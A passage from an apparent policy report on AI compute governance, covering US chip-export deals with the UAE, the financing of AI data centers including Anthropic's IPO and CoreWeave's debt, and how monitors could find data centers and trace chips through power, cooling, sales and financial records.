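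Security at the data centers was only part of the reason for the change. *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, says the UAE persuaded the White House that it was a reliable ally by carrying out dozens of airstrikes against Iran and intercepting hundreds of missiles. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, countered that being a good partner in the war doesn't show that a country can keep a data center secure. Democrats in Congress also pointed to a $500 million investment that Sheikh Tahnoun, the UAE's national security adviser, and others made in a Trump family cryptocurrency company in January 2025. The White House denied any conflict of interest. Even without one, a government that uses chip access to reward an ally has less freedom to use it to enforce security rules.

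The war also affected plans for the campus. Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE in March, and in April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target. Reuters reported in September that officials would probably spread the later phases across the country, put some buildings underground and add air defenses. G42 said work was progressing as planned.

Even the electricity would not come only from spare capacity. The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) calculates that the full campus would raise the country's electricity consumption by a quarter. The UAE is building a 1 GW gas plant for data centers, and a solar and battery project that should deliver another gigawatt around the clock from 2027. State-backed companies plan the power plants, the lines and much of the demand together, which lets them build faster than American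 utilities. A network of scattered sites would lose some of this advantage, because each site needs its own grid connection, backup power and cooling.

Saudi Arabia has a similar plan but is further behind. In November 2025, Humain, an AI company owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, received approval for as many chips as G42. According to The National's *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity* (2026), Humain aims for more than 6 GW by 2034, and in October 2026 it announced an 84 MW project with Nvidia. The July rule covered only the UAE, so Humain still depends on licenses.

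### From uniform tiers to separate deals

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have set the terms for every host in advance by sorting countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies could buy chips almost freely, while China, Russia and other countries under a US arms embargo could buy essentially none. Every other country could buy up to about 790 million TPP (total processing performance) through 2027, equivalent to roughly 50,000 H100s, and could double that limit by signing an agreement with the US government.

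Operators could exceed the cap if they met security standards and obtained special status. An American cloud company with this status could place up to 7% of its AI computing power in any one middle-tier country, but had to keep at least half in the United States. A company with 2 million H100-equivalents could therefore have put up to 140,000 in the UAE. A 1 GW campus can power about 769,000 H100s, so several companies would have had to share even the first phase of Stargate.

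A uniform rule keeps the exporting country from playing favorites, since a host can't get a higher cap by joining a war or promising investment. It also stops hosts from playing one American agency off against another. But the AI Diffusion Rule treated friendly countries such as Poland, Switzerland and Israel as risks, and any cap set years ahead will be wrong for some countries. Industry and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. BIS took another 18 months to replace it, and the UAE negotiated its exemption in the meantime.

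The rule that formally rescinded the tiers in November 2026 is better known for its restrictions on Chinese companies that rent chips abroad. For host countries, it left a patchwork:

| Host | AI Diffusion Rule (never enforced) | Rules in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Close allies, such as Germany and Japan | No cap | No license for ordinary customers |
| UAE | Cap, unless the operator has special status | License, except for listed companies and government agencies |
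| Saudi Arabia | Same | License |
| Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | Same | License, except for US-headquartered recipients whose suppliers report monthly |

The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the last group, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). BIS will also watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) lists import restrictions among the possible penalties.

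Malaysia had no such bargain. It benefited most from Southeast Asia's data center boom while it could import chips without a license. Because no license was required, Washington had no approval to withhold and asked for little in return. The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia’s tech ambitions* reports that most analysts now expect Malaysia to lose the most from the new rule, because investors are waiting to learn how BIS will grant licenses and Chinese customers may leave. The license requirement gives Washington something to trade, and the exemption gives American cloud companies an advantage over Malaysian ones.

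### Does the United States keep control?

Washington can stop future chip shipments under these deals, as their supporters say. G42's approval lapses in April 2027, and BIS can refuse to renew it. But that date gives G42 a reason to import as many chips as it can before then, and the lapse by itself does not affect chips that have already arrived.

How much a chip cutoff hurts a host country depends on what the country wants to use the chips for. If the computing power of the largest sites keeps growing about 3.2-fold a year, a campus that matched them and then received no more chips would have 31% of their computing power after one year and 10% after two. This would end any ambition to train frontier models there, but it would matter much less to a government that mainly wanted to run existing models. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said that Stargate UAE will be able to connect every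 Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced models.

The November rule's limits on renting to Chinese companies also cover chips already installed. BIS can enforce these limits against an American operator in American courts, but its main sanction against a state-backed Emirati operator is again to withhold future chips.

Washington must also be willing to carry out its threat to cut off chips. The UAE hosts American troops, has fought alongside them and has promised more than a trillion dollars in investment. A president who cut off its chips over a security lapse would put that relationship at risk. The UAE would also lose from a break, because it relies on the United States for protection from Iran.

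This is why the operator's nationality matters. The US government can order an American company to stop a training run or delete a model anywhere in the world. It has less power over G42, which may explain the demand that G42 become American. According to EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026), export control experts had never seen such a clause and didn't know how G42 could satisfy it. Registering the company in a US state would change little. Selling a majority stake to Americans would give US owners and courts authority over its managers. In either case, Emirati police could still enter the buildings and the Emirati utility could still cut the power.

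The UAE seems unlikely to seize the chips outright for now, because it would gain one generation of chips, without support or replacements, and lose its main military protector. A more realistic danger is that a host could press the operator for priority for its own agencies, access to customers' data or limits on what a model may say about its rulers. An operator with billions of dollars of chips on site might agree, and the US government might not find out.

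The host's other option is to buy from China. Huawei has tried to sell chips to the UAE, according to ServerNews, but it can't yet supply a campus of this size. Huawei's large systems use about 1.9 kW per H100-equivalent, as estimated earlier, so 1 GW could run about 530,000 H100-equivalents, or 60% of Huawei's expected output for 2026. The full 5 GW campus would take three years of production at that rate, and Chinese buyers are already queuing for the chips. If Huawei reached Epoch AI's optimistic forecast for 2030, the campus would need 15 to 22% of a year's production. The United States would then have much less influence over hosts, even if its own chips were still better.

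Washington therefore has strong control over how fast these campuses grow in the next few years, and weaker control over what happens inside them.

### Could a bargain include safety conditions?

The published terms of these deals concern security and aim to keep chips and models away from China and other adversaries. None requires a developer to test a model for dangerous capabilities, report an accident or stop a training run. Governments could have agreed to more in private, but none has claimed to.

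The AI Diffusion Rule came closest. BIS meant it to give large clusters to destinations and companies that accepted "safety and security mitigations", according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. In practice, these mitigations were mostly protections against theft and diversion, including a license requirement for exporting the weights (the trained numbers) of the most powerful closed models. BIS never enforced that requirement, and Morrison Foerster reports that the November rule removed it.

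Safety conditions would not be hard to draft. BIS could approve an operator only if it gave US officials the results of tests for cyberattack and bioweapon capabilities before training above a compute threshold. BIS could then check compliance each time the approval came up for renewal. The November rule already treats chips that run shopping recommendations differently from chips that train other models, so BIS has accepted that a license can depend on what the chips compute.

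The difficulty is persuading either government to ask for safety conditions. A host would resent conditions that Washington doesn't impose on the same companies at home, and a developer could avoid them by training in Texas and using the foreign campus only for inference. Each safety condition would also compete with other American requests, such as investment or military cooperation, which took priority in the UAE's case.

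Hosts could set conditions themselves. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that a government able to shorten approvals can do much to shape its bargains with developers. They estimate that saving a year on a 1 GW campus would be worth about $5.5 billion, if the value grows in proportion to size. A developer should accept almost any testing or reporting rule that costs less than this. Offering faster approval works only while the developer has no equally fast alternative, so competing hosts would tend to drop the conditions.

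### A coalition of allied hosts

Phillips-Robins and colleagues propose that democracies stop competing in this way and form a "compute coalition". Members would fast-track one another's investments, support industries whose supply chains now run through rival countries, jointly research AI safety and security, and adopt common standards for transparency and incident reporting. They argue that no democracy can build the world's AI infrastructure alone, and that authoritarian governments are more likely to hide accidents. They want democracies to host a larger share of computing power but say they aren't calling for faster growth overall.

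The common standards are the most valuable part for governance, because a developer unhappy with one member's reporting rules couldn't escape them by moving to another. Several likely members also control parts of the chip supply chain, including the Netherlands with ASML's machines and South Korea with memory. This could give them bargaining power with Washington that no Gulf state has.

The main practical objection is that coalition members build slowly. Opening a data center takes 40 months in South Korea and 34 in Britain, compared with 22 in the UAE. The coalition would have to fix its members' grids and permitting before developers had much reason to build there. The war has narrowed the gap somewhat. In the model, a long conflict that delayed Emirati projects by a year and raised building and insurance costs would leave the UAE in sixth place, 7.8% behind the United States.

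The American government may not want such a coalition either. On 20 November 2026 Trump threatened to tax American companies that build data centers overseas, and he didn't limit the threat to data centers outside the alliance.

Whether the coalition would speed up AI depends on which input is scarce. If chips are scarce, new sites in Finland or Canada would mostly move computing power from one country to another, as the coalition's proponents intend. If electricity is scarce, the same sites would let developers run chips that would otherwise sit idle, and total computing power would grow faster. In that case, the common safety standards would have to be in place before the fast tracks, because members would lose much of their bargaining power once the data centers were running.

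Membership is harder to settle. A coalition limited to democracies would leave out the UAE, the fastest builder in the study, and give it more reason to turn to China. Admitting the UAE would weaken the argument about authoritarian hosts. The United States has already chosen a looser group. The UAE joined its Pax Silica initiative on technology supply chains in January 2026, and in November it was one of nine American partners that pledged to safeguard sensitive AI technology.

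## When capital is the limit: revenue, lenders and investors

The campuses in Texas and the Gulf go ahead only if someone pays for them. AI development is capital-bound when more chips and the power to run them are available, but nobody will fund the purchase. Chip makers would then have unsold stock, finished data centers would stand empty, and the price of renting a chip would fall.

### Where the money comes from

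Large technology companies paid for the first years of AI data center construction mainly with profits from their other businesses, but they have since turned to debt. According to CNA's *AI debt selloff exposes growing divide in financing its growth*, AI-related borrowers issued more than $500 billion of debt from the start of 2026 to early December. The biggest cloud companies (hyperscalers) raised $279 billion of that, over 2.5 times what they borrowed through bonds in all of 2025.

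A bond's yield is the annual return a buyer earns at its current price, and a high yield usually means investors see high risk. Yields in late 2026 depended heavily on what backed the debt.

| Source of money | What the funder relies on | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cash flow | The company's existing business | Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft |
| Shares | Future growth | Anthropic's stock-market listing, $81.3 billion |
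| Bonds of large companies | The earnings of the whole company | Hyperscalers' bonds, $279 billion |
| Project bonds | Rent from one site | $1.1 billion at 9.25% for a Virginia site |
| Unsecured bonds of smaller cloud companies | The borrower's survival | CoreWeave, at about 17.5% |
| Chip-backed loans | Chips that the lender can seize | CoreWeave's next loan, expected at 7 to 7.5% |
| Supplier financing | Future sales to the borrower | Broadcom's backing for Anthropic's chip leases |

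CoreWeave, which rents AI chips to other companies, is the only tenant of the Virginia site. Zhao reports in *AI算力融资正被重新定价* that investors demanded a return about 2.7 percentage points higher than on similarly rated bonds because all the rent depends on this one risky company.

The higher yield matters less for chips than for buildings. Repaying $1 billion over five years, roughly the useful life of a chip, costs $246 million a year at 7.25% and $316 million at 17.5%, or 29% more. Over the 15 years that a building's lease might run, the same increase in yield raises the annual payment by 72%. Expensive credit therefore discourages building new sites and power plants more than buying chips for existing sites.

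Suppliers also fund their customers. Nvidia holds shares in Anthropic and CoreWeave and lends heavily to AI companies that buy its chips, according to NHPR's *The AI boom had a really bad week* (2026). This funding keeps orders coming while confidence lasts, but if a large customer failed, Nvidia would lose both a borrower and a buyer.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI earn and owe

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had to publish its accounts before it listed its shares in November 2026. The table uses figures from the prospectus and the offering, as reported in Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026), Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) and Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* (2026).

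| Anthropic | Amount | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, 2025 | $4.6 billion | Full-year accounts |
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | Interim accounts, normally unaudited |
| Operating result, third quarter | Loss of $567 million | Interim accounts, normally unaudited |
| Annualized revenue, 31 October | $81 billion | Company's extrapolation from recent sales |
| Cash, short-term investments and available credit, 30 September | $146.6 billion | Interim, normally unaudited |
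| New money from the November share sales | About $105 billion | Calculated from the terms, before fees |
| Purchase commitments and leases | $895.4 billion | Company's disclosure |

The filing also shows a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, but this is a poor measure of Anthropic's cash needs. The company had borrowed through convertible notes, which lenders can exchange for shares. When the company's value rose, the notes' value rose too, and accounting rules record that increase as a loss. Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026) attributes much of the loss to this effect.

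Almost all of Anthropic's commitments are for computing. More than $70 billion falls due within a year and more than $450 billion by 2030, an average of over $100 billion a year. If Anthropic's revenue levelled off at $81 billion a year, its reserves could cover the gap for a few years, but it could hardly order more computing. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) also concludes that revenue has to reach hundreds of billions of dollars a year to recoup the spending.

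OpenAI is still private and publishes no comparable accounts, so outsiders depend on company statements, leaks and estimates. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent around $6 billion on compute in mid-2024 and $13 billion a year later. OpenAI's Stargate project alone calls for more than $500 billion of investment over four years, according to the think tank CEPA. The company's commitments to Oracle are part of the same expansion.

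Money was not the limit for Anthropic in late 2026. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the company had raised $141 billion by the end of June and still had about $131 billion. Over the next three months it paid a premium for short-term computing capacity because its cheaper long-term capacity wasn't ready. In the CEPA article, Elly Rostoum makes the same argument about the industry, saying she fears a shortage of factories, memory and power more than a bubble.

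Smaller companies can be short of capital even when leading ones are not. The Straits Times reports that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, an AI computing system, costs $8 million, which is too much for smaller Chinese developers. CoreWeave plans no new unsecured borrowing through 2027 at current yields, though its chip-backed loan should cover more than 90% of the associated spending.

### From capability to revenue to compute, and back

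Better models attract customers, and the revenue pays for the compute that trains the next models and serves more customers. Investors speed this up by paying for compute before the revenue arrives. Understanding AI reports that Anthropic's quarterly sales rose from $4.7 billion to $11.6 billion in the spring of 2026. In November the company found buyers for about 19% more shares than it had first planned to sell, according to Khaleej Times.

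Because funding for compute depends on expected revenue, a missed forecast can lead a developer to cut its compute spending even while sales are rising. Suppose a developer with $80 billion of revenue expects $240 billion next year and commits $120 billion to compute. If revenue grows by only half, to $120 billion, the compute commitment uses up all of it. The developer then has to raise money from investors who have just seen it miss its forecast, or order less compute for the next model. A weaker next model would in turn hurt the following year's revenue.

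Anthropic had a mild version of this in the third quarter. Its quarterly growth slowed from 144% to 47%, expensive short-term compute pushed it back into an operating loss, and price cuts and discounts cost it about $600 million. Mowshowitz blames the slower growth partly on customers' dislike of several Claude models and on a strong rival from OpenAI. He expects growth to recover with a better model, Opus 5.5. Annualized revenue rose by $10 billion, or 14%, in October, but that only matched the third quarter's average monthly pace.

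### Can spending keep growing after 2029?

*Slowdown After 2028*, a 2025 essay on an online forum, argues that the current pace of scaling cannot outlast the decade unless AI becomes an enormous commercial success. Its case rests on the cost of the largest training system:

| Year | Cost of the system | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $4–5 billion | 100,000 H100s |
| 2026 | $22–28 billion | OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas |
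| 2028 | $140 billion | Cost keeps growing 2.35-fold a year |
| 2030 | $770 billion | Same |

Computing power grows because spending rises and because chips do more for each dollar. The essay puts total growth at about 3.55-fold a year and the gain from better chips at 1.4-fold. Once spending levels off, computing power grows only 1.4-fold a year. The essay projects that training systems will become 2,000 times more powerful between 2022 and 2028. At 1.4-fold a year, the next 2,000-fold increase would take 22 years.

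Epoch AI expects a slowdown for a related reason. Investors won't pay for a thousandfold expansion at once, so they fund one step and see what it earns before deciding on the next. Each step also takes longer, because a developer can rent chips immediately and buy them within about half a year, but needs one to two years for a data center and four to five for a new chip factory. Epoch's best guess is that every tenfold increase adds about a year, which would delay a trillion-dollar cluster from around 2030 to 2035. It acknowledges that developers can sometimes build much faster, as xAI did in Memphis.

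Readers of the essay questioned the size of the slowdown. One expected chip sellers' profit margins to shrink, so that each dollar would buy more compute. The essay's author replied that even removing 60% of the cost would save only about 2.8 of the 22 years. Another reader thought that growing chip production would keep compute rising 1.56-fold a year, which would produce a 2,000-fold increase in about 17 years. A third expected AI progress to slow visibly only in 2031 or 2032, because algorithms would keep improving for a while on the compute already built.

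Revenue since then has strengthened the case against a slowdown but hasn't settled it. Anthropic's $250 billion of available money exceeds the cost of the 2028 system, which the essay considered only "borderline plausible", although much of that money already has other uses. The 2030 system would cost about $154 billion a year if its owner spread the price over five years. If Anthropic's revenue doubled every year from $81 billion, it would reach $648 billion by late 2029, and the system would take about 24% of it. At 30% annual growth, revenue would be $178 billion and the system would take 87%, before the cost of staff, electricity or serving customers. The argument therefore depends on whether revenue comes close to doubling each year for three more years. Few companies of this size have done that, but Anthropic's growth of more than 1,000% in the year before was also rare.

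### Who can withhold the money

Lenders have the most direct influence because they can write conditions into a loan. The Business Times' *Data centre financing may hit the brakes* describes a proposed term under which GMI Cloud, a small cloud company, would have to repay $300 million early if the United States put its customer Tencent on a restricted list. A lender could in principle also require safety tests before a training run, but it would have a financial reason to do so only if it thought an accident might prevent repayment.

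Shareholders often have less control than one would expect from the size of their investment. At Anthropic, a company of its founders holds a single share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, and a trust without a financial stake elects most of the board, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Outside shareholders can sell their shares, which reduces how much the company can raise by issuing new ones, but they can't use their votes to make it train more slowly or faster. Big investors that also sell compute, such as Nvidia, Google and Amazon, have more influence, and they profit when their customers grow.

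Regulators influence funding indirectly. Bank supervisors can make banks hold more capital against risky loans, though private funds could then lend instead. Securities regulators can demand disclosure, and Anthropic's filing gave the public its first detailed account of the company's commitments, which also helps anyone monitoring compute. Insurers could stop some projects by refusing cover that lenders require. Regulators have these powers to protect depositors, investors and policyholders, so a regulator who used them to slow frontier AI would need a financial justification or a new law.

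No one coordinates these decisions, and investors change their minds quickly. *CoreWeave borrowing costs drop from 10% to 7% in six months* (Stan, 2026) reports that a data center company borrowed money for a CoreWeave site at 7% in June 2026, down from 10% the previous November. CoreWeave's own bonds, issued in June at 9.675%, yielded about 15% by mid-October, according to *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (EconoTimes, 2026), and about 17.5% by early December. A developer that depended on this market could have raised money in June and found it unaffordable in October, even if it trained its models just as safely.

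Expected return is also a poor guide to the worst risks. Mowshowitz jokes that if AI killed everyone, Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically. Investors can profit from predicting an ordinary accident, a lawsuit or a ban, but not from predicting extinction, so market prices barely reflect that risk.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that safety problems had little visible effect on funding. NHPR's account of the November sell-off, in which the technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell 10% in a week, names higher interest rates, the midterm elections and the turmoil at Nvidia, but no safety incident. CNA's analysis attributes differences in bond yields to debt levels, construction delays and the quality of tenants. Anthropic sold its shares above the expected price range even though its prospectus warned of harm from uncontrolled models. The clearest connection is at OpenAI, whose chief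 executive, Sam Altman, said it had delayed its listing to address safety concerns. The company chose to do this, so the delay doesn't show that investors would have refused to buy. Loan contracts are mostly private, so lenders may have added safety terms that no one has reported.

### Banks halt loans for ByteDance's data centers

The November 2026 rule on remote access to chips led banks to pause a $480 million loan within days, even though it regulates exporters and data center operators rather than banks. Aolani Cloud, a Singapore company, wanted the money to buy Nvidia chips for a Malaysian data center that would serve ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Bankers at five lenders told colleagues that they might withdraw, and some called the loan dead, according to The Straits Times' *Banks pause US$480 million chip loan tied to China’s ByteDance*.

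NDTV's *Billions In Data Centre Deals Grind To Halt After Chip Curbs* reports that lenders delayed a $6.6 billion loan to Bridge Data Centres, which also serves ByteDance, and that one bank declined a $372 million loan for a site used by Alibaba. Citigroup, Standard Chartered and Singapore's main banks began reviewing their data center clients. DayOne, whose biggest customer is ByteDance, paused its plans for a US listing.

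Lenders to these companies rely on the customer's contract and sometimes on the chips as collateral. Under the rule, an operator that can't get a license may lose ByteDance's rent, and a bank that seizes the chips has to find a buyer or tenant that the rule allows. A loan that looked safe can therefore become risky before the government has refused any license.

Banks also became cautious outside the five countries where the rule requires new chip licenses. One lender to a data center in Japan, for example, sought legal advice on whether the change could force early repayment. S&P analysts expected lenders to remain cautious even if Washington reversed the rule immediately. Loans to Asia-Pacific data center companies had totaled about $49 billion since 2023, so this caution could slow construction well beyond the deals in the news, though it probably won't stop it. Clear license decisions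 would revive many of the loans.

Power shortages and elections affected funding in the same way. S&P downgraded the bonds of a Chicago data center after delays in power transmission pushed its opening into 2028. *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026) linked a 4.4% fall in the S&P 500 to the midterm votes for data center limits. A government that wants lenders to care about safety may get further by setting a licensing condition that puts repayment at risk than by appealing to lenders directly.

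### Would a slump act as a pause?

Some people who want AI to slow down hope that investors will do the work that governments won't. A slump would certainly reduce the growth of computing power, but compute already in place would keep running. Suppose a developer's purchases of computing power have been growing 3.5-fold a year, because it spends 2.5 times as much each year on chips that are 1.4 times better value. Ignoring chips that wear out, its total compute after one more year would depend on its spending as follows:

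| Spending in the next year | Growth in total compute |
|---|---|
| Grows 2.5-fold again | 3.5-fold |
| Stays the same | 2-fold |
| Falls by half | 1.5-fold |
| Stops completely | None |

Even a crash that halved spending would leave the developer with 50% more compute than it had before. The developers best able to train frontier models would probably not cut that deeply. Over three months, the extra yield that investors demanded on the bonds of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft rose by only 0.15 percentage points, compared with more than 5.5 points for CoreWeave's. Hank Smith of Haverford Trust, an investment firm, told NHPR that he doesn't expect such companies to fail as many dot-com firms did in 2000. Oracle is more exposed because its debts are large relative to its cash flow.

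Developers would cut projects they haven't yet signed contracts for, mostly future sites and power plants. Many existing bills are fixed. Anthropic has to pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft about $250 billion "regardless of actual usage", so leaving those chips idle would save it almost nothing. If customers didn't need the chips, it would do better to use them for training. Discretionary spending would be easier to cut, which puts safety research at risk because much of it brings in no immediate revenue. But a company that sells to cautious businesses might protect that research, since an accident would be especially costly when money was short.

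If a cloud company failed, its lenders would take the chips and sell or rent them to someone with money and electricity, most likely a hyperscaler or a well-funded developer. CoreWeave reported $104 billion of unfulfilled orders, so its customers would have good reason to take over its capacity if it failed. Shareholders would be wiped out and lenders would lose money, but few chips would be switched off for long. More of the world's computing power would then belong to the few companies already at the frontier.

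An impressive new model would be one of the best reasons for investors to expect better profits and return, so a slump could end just as AI became more capable. Governments might also end it early. AI investment helped the American economy grow at an annual rate of 3.4% in the most recent quarter, and AI shares make up a large part of many pension funds, so a president facing a recession would have strong reasons to support new data centers, whatever the state of AI safety.

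## What chips, power and money reveal to a monitor

Governments can also use chips, power and money to find out what AI developers are doing, whether or not the input is scarce. A monitor, such as a national regulator or a team of international inspectors, has three questions to answer:

1. Does a facility exist, and how big is it?
2. Who owns it, and who uses it?
3. What is it computing?

Answering one of a monitor's questions often doesn't help with the others. In November 2026, for example, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the AI computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch's analysts work mostly from satellite images and public documents, so outsiders can estimate the size of a Chinese site without entering it. But they can't tell from its size whether the chips are training a model or running one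 for customers.

| | Does a facility exist? | Who owns or uses it? | What is it computing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Partly: sales records show how many chips exist, but seldom where they are | Mostly for owners, much less for users | No |
| Power | Yes, for most sites above about 10 MW | Sometimes, from permits and utility contracts | No |
| Money | Partly: loans and leases can name a site before construction starts | Partly: contracts name the parties, but many are private | No |

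### Finding a site by its power and cooling

Chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, so a large AI data center needs a lot of power and cooling equipment, which is easy to see from above. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data center database describes three features that together distinguish these sites from warehouses and factories: cooling units around the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and a substation.

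Analysts can also estimate a site's power from its cooling equipment. One building at Google's data center in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. From this, Epoch's model estimated 210.5 MW of cooling capacity, and the water flow stated in a permit implied almost exactly the same number. In other cases where Epoch had a figure for comparison, the model's estimates were 77% to 118% of that figure, although Epoch had adjusted the model partly to fit those cases. Errors can be much larger if analysts misidentify the equipment. They first estimated a Microsoft building in Wisconsin at an implausible 1.5 GW because they mistook its condensers for cooling towers.

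Permits provide a useful check on estimates of a data center's power capacity. American data centers normally need air permits for their diesel generators, and these permits list the number of generators and their capacity. For the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch compared six sources, which gave between 139 and 190 MW per building, and settled on 147 MW. As more data centers generate their own electricity, environmental permits may become a better record of their power use than utility bills.

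Small sites are harder to find. Raymond Koopmanschap and Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that works on threats to humanity's survival, examined this problem in *How to Catch a GPU*. They conclude that satellites can reliably find a data center of about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100-equivalents, if nobody is trying to hide it. A site of that size needs cooling towers or a large chiller plant, but the building itself may cover only 2,000 square meters. Only 3% of American commercial buildings up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so the towers stand out. Smaller sites lose this distinguishing feature:

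| Size in H100-equivalents | Continuous power | Cooling visible from outside | Other customers with a similar load |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant, unusual for a small building | Cryptocurrency mines, smelters, paper mills |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, also common on hospitals and hotels | Large supermarkets, cold-storage warehouses |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Millions of mid-sized businesses |

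The 10 MW floor is only a rough guide because it comes from a single study, in which Joshua Clymer tested a program that looks for data centers in satellite images. The program found every site above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the real floor could be anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten add that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites than public researchers can.

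A site that satellites can see may still go unnoticed if nobody looks in the right place. Epoch's analysts usually learn of a site from news reports, company announcements or other databases before they examine any images. They acknowledge that they miss many sites below 100 MW, a threshold ten times Koopmanschap and Barten's floor.

With a utility's cooperation, a monitor could search electricity records for customers whose demand stays high and steady day and night. At 10 MW, the search would also turn up many customers that have nothing to do with AI. In the United States alone, officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites with a combined capacity of about 10,000 MW. Power records therefore work best with satellite images, since an ordinary-looking building may use a surprising amount of electricity.

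### The chip supply chain as a ledger

Monitors can also start from the chips. A few factories make nearly all of them, and a few companies sell them, so their records work like a ledger of how many chips exist and who bought them. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch's public inventory to show how far this ledger reaches without any government's help:

| AI chips worldwide | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
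| Total counted | 20.2 million | 100% |
| Traced to the company that owns them | 15.7 million | 78% |
| Attributed to China as a whole | 1.12 million | 6% |
| Other owners, some of them unknown | 3.36 million | 17% |
| Located in an identified facility | About 3 million | 15% |

The public therefore knew who owned about 12.7 million chips but not which buildings held them. Epoch AI had looked only for large, visible facilities, so the 15% doesn't show how many chips a determined search could find. By 6 November 2026, Epoch estimated that its database covered 45% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30 to 78%. The two percentages may not measure the same thing, but coverage has clearly improved.

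The company that owns AI chips is often not the one using them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts rented chips under the cloud company that rents them out, so OpenAI and Anthropic hardly appear in it, even though they are among the largest users. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how many chips each company uses, with much wider margins of error. It estimates that Google DeepMind used between 1.0 and 2.5 million H100-equivalents in December 2025. The range is wide because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips between DeepMind, cloud customers and its own products. The range for SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, is narrower, at 0.55 to 0.70 million, probably because it owned most of the chips it used.

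The ledger also doesn't track chips after their first sale. Epoch AI's *FAQ* notes that sellers record revenue when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a server assembler. Months can pass before a data center switches the chips on, and some never reach the country listed on the paperwork. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the computing power in China. Epoch's figures for Chinese owners leave out smuggled chips, so some of the 3.36 million chips with other owners are probably in China.

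Customs records can expose part of this trade. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The $3.2 billion gap is large enough to investigate, but it doesn't prove smuggling, because customs records can also differ for ordinary reasons, such as how each country counts goods in transit.

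Koopmanschap and Barten think further research could trace many of the remaining chips, leaving around a million unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. But a single site with a million H100s would need about 1.3 GW and be very hard to miss, so the figure is more useful as a limit on the combined size of all hidden sites. A million chips could fill about 60 clusters the size of the one that trained Llama 3.1 405B.

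### Financial records

Much of the chip ledger is estimated from financial records. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for counting chips divides the sellers' revenue by estimated prices. In the year to January 2025, Nvidia earned $102.3 billion from data center computing products, but it doesn't consistently report how much came from each chip. If an analyst assumes that all of this revenue came from chips costing $30,000 each, the count is 3.4 million. If the true average price was $33,000, the count should be 3.1 million. A price error of about 10% thus overstates the count by about 300,000 chips, roughly the low end of Epoch's smuggling estimate.

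Financial records also don't show ownership clearly, because a data center may belong to a joint venture between a technology company and outside investors, or serve as collateral for a loan. Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed eight sets of proposals for international AI agreements. Seven include a registry of chip locations, but only two include financial intelligence.

Companies borrow money and sign leases before they build, so a monitor who reads their financial filings can learn about a site before a satellite could see it. Anthropic's prospectus, for instance, showed how much the company had committed to spend on computing for years ahead. Private companies publish much less, although OpenAI has volunteered that it had about 0.2 GW of computing capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. No other leading developer has disclosed its capacity over time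 in this form.

### Why hidden sites are the hardest problem

Koopmanschap and Barten's main argument concerns what an agreement to limit AI would require. They start from the principle that any computing capacity large enough to break the agreement must be under control, and they divide the job into three problems:

- **Preventing escape.** No monitored facility may break the rules.
- **Preventing uncontrolled acquisition.** All newly made chips must go to monitored facilities.
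- **Detecting hidden capacity.** Monitors must find existing chips that nobody has declared.

They then ask what happens to each problem as the compute threshold falls. They expect the threshold to fall because better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a dangerous model, and better chips fit more computing into a smaller site.

In their view, preventing escape becomes more expensive but remains feasible. Inspectors monitor each chip individually, so the job is similar whether a violation takes 100,000 chips or 1,000. If they can't tell what a facility is doing, they can shut it down as a last resort, because all its chips are in one place.

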